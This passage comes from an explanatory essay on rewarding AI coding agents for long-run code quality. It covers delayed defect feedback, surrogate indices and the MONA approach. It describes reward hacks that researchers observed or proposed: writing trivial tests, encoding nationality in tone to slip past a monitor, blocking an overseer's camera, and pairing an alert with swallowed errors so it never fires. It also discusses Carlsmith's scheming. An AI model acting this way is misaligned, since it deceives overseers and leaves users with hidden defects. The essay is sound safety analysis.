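which means that c must exceed 14. One revert would have to cost more than fourteen successes earn, and many such penalties would fall on careful patches.

An incident also has several causes. When the shop loses its orders, the obvious cause is the database outage. Someone would have to trace the loss to the commit that swallowed the exception before training could penalize the right patch. Training on incident reports could even favour the shortcut, because the careful patch stops with an error that somebody reports at once, while the orders lost by the shortcut may go unnoticed for weeks.

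### Delayed feedback in advertising

Online advertisers have a similar problem with delay, and have developed ways to learn from incomplete labels. They want to predict whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy something, which they call a conversion. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions happen on the first day and the rest are spread over a month. Waiting the full 30 days before training makes the predictions badly out of date, but training immediately mislabels every late buyer as a non-buyer.

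To solve this, Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay between a click and a purchase. A missing purchase counts as a real negative if much more time has passed than the predicted delay, but not if it is too early to tell. *Display advertising* (2017) describes the result as a mixture model, because a click without a purchase may come from someone who will never buy or from someone who hasn't bought yet.

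The same reasoning applies to defects. Let p be the chance that a patch contains a defect that will eventually surface, m the median delay and e the number of days that have passed without one. If delays follow an exponential distribution, the simplest choice, the chance that the patch is still hiding a defect is

p × 2^(−e/m) / (1 − p + p × 2^(−e/m))

For Nova, p is 0.25 and m is 97. The chance that a patch is defective falls only from 25% to about 21% after 28 days with no defect found, to 15% after 90 days, and to about 2% after a year. Without this correction, fewer than 5% of month-old patches would be labeled defective, and a predictor trained on them would predict that nearly all code is sound.

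Several of the assumptions behind such models fit code poorly. The easiest to check is the exponential curve, which implies that three quarters of defects surface within twice the median delay. In the projects that Cabral and colleagues studied, it took about 2.5 to 9.3 times the median. For Nova, the curve predicts that 15% of defects remain undiscovered after 268 days, but the true figure is 25%, so a model using the curve would treat old code as clean too soon. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in advertising, where delays are long-tailed, vary between advertisers, often match no standard curve and change over time. Its method also allows several conversions per click, which is closer to latent debt, where one patch can cause several separate problems.

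Other differences between purchases and defects are harder to correct with a better curve. An advertiser can ignore purchases made after a 30-day cut-off, but a defect that surfaces after a year still costs money. A purchase is also clearly recorded, whereas someone has to notice a defect and trace it.

The most serious difference is that training can change the delay. Suppose two kinds of patch each have a 25% chance of containing a defect, but the median delay is 30 days for one kind and 300 for the other. After 28 days, about 12% of the first kind have shown a defect, but only 1.6% of the second. A reward based on those 28 days would penalize the first kind more than seven times as often, and the model would learn to write defects that take longer to appear, for example by swallowing exceptions. A delay model could allow for this by predicting a separate delay for each kind of patch, but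 it would have to learn those delays from old code, where the new habit might be rare.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Economists have a way to avoid waiting altogether. A *surrogate index* predicts a long-term outcome from several early ones. Athey and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, and companies now use it widely to judge experiments. Using historical data, a researcher fits a prediction of the long-term outcome Y from the early outcomes S and the circumstances X that existed beforehand:

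μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

In a new experiment, the researcher measures S after a short time, computes μ for everyone and compares the two groups' averages. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, also describes a cruder version, the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Anyone who reads Cursor's +2.28% as a lasting gain in persistence is using an autosurrogate.

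For code, Y could be the cost of a patch over the following year. X would describe the project and the request, and S might include the user's reply, whether the patch is still in place after a week, and any errors in the first few days. The index would then estimate the terminal value V(s_T), with its sign reversed. It also avoids the problem of old data, since the year-old patches are used only to fit the prediction, which then scores patches from the current model.

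*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for the index to be correct. The first, *unconfoundedness*, requires that no unobserved factor affects both which treatment people get and their outcomes. Cursor can meet this condition by randomly assigning users to versions of the model, as in an A/B test.

The second is *surrogacy*, which requires that once S and X are known, the treatment someone received makes no further difference to Y. All of the new model's long-run effects must therefore show up in the early outcomes, and a latent defect by definition does not. Suppose that in the historical data 20% of patches needed repair within a week and went on to cost 0.5 each, while the other 80% cost 0.1, for an average of 0.18. With a new version of the model, a quarter of the patches that would have needed repair in the first week have faults that stay hidden until later, and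 these patches still cost 0.5 each. First-week repairs fall to 15%, so the index predicts an average cost of 0.16, but the true average is still 0.18.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that adding more early outcomes helps because together they capture more of the treatment's long-term effect. These could include a check for overly broad exception handlers or a quality grader's score. But surrogacy can fail even when the early outcomes capture the whole effect, if something unobserved influences both the early and the late ones. For example, a disciplined team writes clear requests, so the agent's edits persist, and also has few incidents. Persistence would then go with low costs in the historical data, and the index would overstate what a model gains by raising persistence. In the worst case, which statisticians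 call the surrogate paradox, the early outcome improves while the later one gets worse.

The remaining condition, *comparability*, requires that early and late outcomes be related in the same way in the historical data and the new experiment. If four times as many developers stop reading the code within a month, a week without repairs is weaker evidence about later outcomes than it was when the index was fitted.

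Surrogate indices can work well where these conditions roughly hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested one on customer revenue over 18 months. From the first month onwards, the index's estimate of a treatment's effect was indistinguishable from the estimate based on actual revenue over the full period. Targeting customers by short-term revenue instead of the index did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. That second result is a reason to prefer an index over raw persistence as a reward.

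In that experiment, however, nobody was optimising against the index while it was in use. The researchers used it to evaluate a fixed set of treatments and could wait 18 months to check it. A model in training is updated thousands of times towards whatever the index rewards, so patches that look good in the first week but cause problems later would become more common. The index would need frequent refitting on code from recent models, but the long-run effects of that code would not yet be known. To check the index properly, Cursor would have to keep one version of Composer frozen for a random share of its users, perhaps for a year, and compare the long-run effects of its code with the index's predictions.

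## What a longer reward window could teach an agent

Basing rewards on follow-up tasks, incident reports or persistence rates lengthens the reward window. An agent trained this way is rewarded for anything that makes later results look better to whoever measures them, and writing careful code is only one way to do that. Some safety researchers therefore want to keep the window short for very capable systems, even where a longer one would measure the work better.

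### The argument for a short window

Training that credits early actions with later rewards can reinforce a plan whose parts achieve little separately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *multi-step reward hack* if the designers would not want the plan and at least two of its steps are needed together to earn the reward. Suppose one agent maintains the shop's software for a month and earns reward for every night without an alert. In the first week, it writes an alert that goes off only when the import stops with an error. In the third week, it makes the import suppress its errors. A reviewer might accept either change on its own, but together they keep the alert from ever going off. Under ordinary training, the two changes would belong to separate episodes, so neither would get credit for the other.

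Another assumption in the argument is that people will sometimes fail to recognise such plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its "Move 37" in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. Go has an exact reward, so a strange move that wins is a good move, but rewards for software measure quality only partially, and an unfamiliar plan that scores well could be either excellent or an exploit. Developers usually change the reward after they spot an exploit, as Cursor did with Composer's two, but this doesn't help with exploits that nobody notices.

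The remaining worry is about the agent's goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action in which its consequences can still affect how the model is updated, which is close to what the reward window means here. A model that cares only about reward has no reason to support a plan that takes six months to produce reward if its window is a day, but it does if the window is six months. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns outcomes after the window ends. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes learns to want as many coins as possible over all time, which may earn just as much reward. Such a model might behave well in training only to protect its goal and gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming.

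This is the least secure part of the argument. Carlsmith thinks month-long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, though he describes part of this intuition as hazy. However, whether the window is five minutes or a year, training penalises a model that gives up reward within it for something later, unless the model is already complying for strategic reasons.

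Experiments offer little direct evidence because none varied the window. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 16 successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 prompts, which invite behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions. The share of answers showing such behaviour was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%. Two judge models agreed on only about 69% of the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. The training used tasks whose answers a program could check immediately, so the result suggests only that reinforcement learning with a short window need not make models more power-seeking.

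*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents in realistic tool environments seldom broke rules to reach a goal. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes did. Hiding a fault earns an agent nothing extra when the reward ignores later failures, but a longer window could make hiding it useful and therefore more likely.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

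MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i that maximises the immediate reward plus everything expected to follow:

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)]

MONA replaces the expected future rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The overseer may think years ahead but must set the approval before seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a poor action look promising.

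They compared the two methods in three small environments, giving both the same rewards.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The starting point was artificial, because the prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

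In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used the summary to decide on the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on nationality, then used the tone to make its decision. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

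The third was a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents learned this trick when trained over a long enough horizon, but not when their training was fully short-sighted.

A search found only one attempt to repeat these results, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), and it covers only the grid. Heath confirmed from the published data that ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none, but did not rerun that comparison in full. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained predictor. The best run never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The runs were very short, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the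 result is stronger evidence that a useful overseer is hard to build than that a learned one is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage. The method gives up good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen, and they preferred better monitoring in the meantime.

A coding agent's standard reward already excludes everything that happens after submission. MONA would keep that limit and add approval, which amounts to an overseer's estimate of the terminal value V(s_T). MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks. If the whole patch counts as one step, the shop's swallowed exception is such a hack, and an overseer still has to recognise it.

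### Three ways to charge for later costs

Later costs can enter the reward in three ways, and each gives the agent something different to influence.

| Design | Later events that affect the reward | What the agent could gain from |
|---|---|---|
| One agent maintains a project for weeks | Its own later work and other people's | Early changes that set up later rewards |
| Others build on one finished patch | The maintainer's results, or incidents in use | Steering the maintainer, or hiding faults from users |
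| An overseer predicts the cost when the task ends | None | Making the patch look better than it is |

The multi-step argument targets the design in which one agent works for weeks, because that agent may write the tests and alerts later used to judge it. The design is attractive because the agent has to work with its own code, as in any long episode.

The closest experiment uses a business simulation rather than coding tasks. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a food wholesaler over 90 days. If the buyer fails to deliver, customers order less for weeks. To train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers restored the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85 and let the model play on to the end. The model earned a reward if its final profit was higher than that of an earlier run from the same morning.

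After only four training updates, the model was tested on a business it had not seen, and it reversed its protection of customers from shortfalls about once per quarter instead of six times. It lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 before training, but the standard error of that difference was $1,133, so the reduction in losses is uncertain.

Established models were poor at this kind of foresight. In 323 simulated quarters where missed deliveries could reduce orders, they noted the connection in 69, and protected every customer within the next three days in only 12 of those. That limits what a long reward window can achieve today, and probably how elaborate a plan it would teach.

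The window can also be longer than the trainers think. Carlsmith discusses a game in which an agent each day either takes 1 point or gives 10 to the next day's agent. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning method does not lead the agent to act on it. In such games, simple policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. Q-learning sometimes learned to give about 90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore rewards from later days. An extra layer of selection on top of training can have a similar effect. If a company released whichever version of its model had the best persistence after a month, it would be selecting for influence over that month, even if every training episode lasted an hour. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to exert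 much weaker pressure than direct training.

**Others build on one patch.** Here the agent acts once and cannot exploit the outcome later, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In the loan experiment, they trained the summariser with MONA but based its approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The summariser soon learned again to encode the nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal.

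If the same model always maintains the code in the follow-up task, a coding agent could learn to write comments or layouts that this particular model handles well, or to leave hints about how to pass the likely tests. Using several maintainer models, and a different one for the final evaluation, would make such signals harder to learn and easier to detect.

A follow-up task in a sandbox finishes within hours and affects nobody, whereas a reward based on live incidents depends on weeks of real people's behaviour, including whether they report a fault and whom they blame. Cabral and colleagues' method of relabelling old changes when a defect turns up needs particular caution if it is used to set rewards. Carlsmith warns that going back to edit old rewards can "extend the episode", because a model might come to care that nobody ever edits them. A coding agent might then care that nobody ever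 traces a fault to its patch.

An overseer can predict the problems the agent's work will cause later, which is roughly how Gagar's grader works. Nothing that happens after the task can change the reward, so the agent can't gain by arranging later events, only by impressing the grader.

How the overseer forms the prediction also matters. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the overseer to judge how much an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. They consider it somewhat less safe to judge how much the action would help if the agent continues the job, and less safe again to use a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Simulating the outcome is riskier still, and waiting for the real outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning. A stronger predictor may foresee that a hidden trick will work and report a good result without mentioning the trick. For code,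 a predictor trained on incident reports could learn that patches that swallow errors seldom appear in those reports, and rate such patches highly.

Real outcomes can still improve the overseer. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict events using only information from before a cutoff date, then scores it on what happened later. A company could train a cost predictor this way, much like a surrogate index. Feedback from later events would reach the agent only slowly, each time the company retrained the predictor on the agent's own patches.

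A model trained with a short reward window could still learn long-range goals. Carlsmith considers rewarding a model now for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profit over the next year. If that works, the model optimises for profit over the year even though its episode lasted minutes. The evaluator's prediction is less precise than the actual result, so it may fail to distinguish the intended goal from a similar but harmful one. An overseer that rewards "code that will be easy to maintain" might produce a model that optimises only for approval, or one that optimises for keeping its code in use. Nobody has tested which of these a coding agent would learn.

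For current coding agents, follow-up tasks in a sandbox seem like a tolerable risk, because trainers can replace the maintainer, inspect the patches and discard the result. Rewarding an agent based on weeks of live incidents is harder to defend, because the agent can mislead the people who supply the reward signal.

### Every window closes

Even a perfectly honest agent would not be penalized for defects that surface after the reward window ends. Lengthening the window moves that cutoff later and sometimes strengthens the bias towards late defects.

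In the earlier example, both kinds of patch have a 25% chance of a defect, with a median delay of 30 days for the fast kind and 300 days for the slow kind. Suppose both are shortcuts with the usual 60% pass rate, while careful work passes 50% of the time and never contains a defect. The break-even condition then gives the charge per discovered defect, in units of one pass, that stops each kind from spreading at the expense of careful work.

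| Window | Fast kind: defects found | Slow kind: defects found | Charge needed, fast kind | Charge needed, slow kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 11.9% of patches | 1.6% | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| 90 days | 21.9% | 4.7% | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 365 days | 25.0% | 14.2% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With a penalty of 1, a 28-day window deters neither fast nor slow defects. A 90-day window deters only the fast ones, so shortcuts that cause slow defects continue to spread. Even a year is not quite long enough to deter slow defects. The difference between the two discovery rates determines how strongly training prefers slow defects to fast ones. It grows from 10 points at 28 days to a peak of about 17 at 111 days, then shrinks. Moving from a one-month window to a three-month one therefore penalises both kinds more, but also gives the agent a stronger reason to prefer slow defects.

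A longer window helps most where people find defects quickly. The penalty needed is inversely proportional to the share of defects found, so waiting until half have been found, instead of a quarter, halves the penalty. In the projects that Cabral and colleagues studied, that took 13 extra days for the editor Brackets, 77 for Nova and almost a year for Spring Integration. Waiting from half to three quarters reduces the penalty by only another third, and takes about four months for Brackets, nearly six for Nova and 20 for Spring Integration. A window of a few weeks could therefore catch a useful share of defects in a widely used application, but a month would catch less than a quarter in a library like Spring Integration.

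A charge at the end of the reward window can cover some of the losses that would come later. On the last day of the wholesale simulation, Bansal and colleagues write off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it and deduct 28 days of the business expected from customers driven away by earlier shortfalls. Without these charges, a buyer could raise the quarter's profit by neglecting customers in the final days. But the designers knew which losses their simulator would produce, and nobody has such a list for a software project.

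Farquhar and colleagues describe a general version, in which the agent optimises the observed rewards for M further steps and an overseer's approval stands in for everything later:

Σ_{j=i}^{i+M} γ^(j−i) r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})

This has the same form as the correction Pardo and colleagues made for the hopping robot, but here an overseer supplies the final value. In the grid experiment, a moderate horizon made up for the overseer's noisy judgement, while a long one brought back the camera trick.

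For the shop, M might cover four weeks of use. An overseer would then inspect the import and penalise the swallowed exception, whether or not the database had failed. But an overseer who could recognise the fault then could also have done so when the task ended, so the longer window helps only with defects that the overseer would miss and that users run into within the four weeks.
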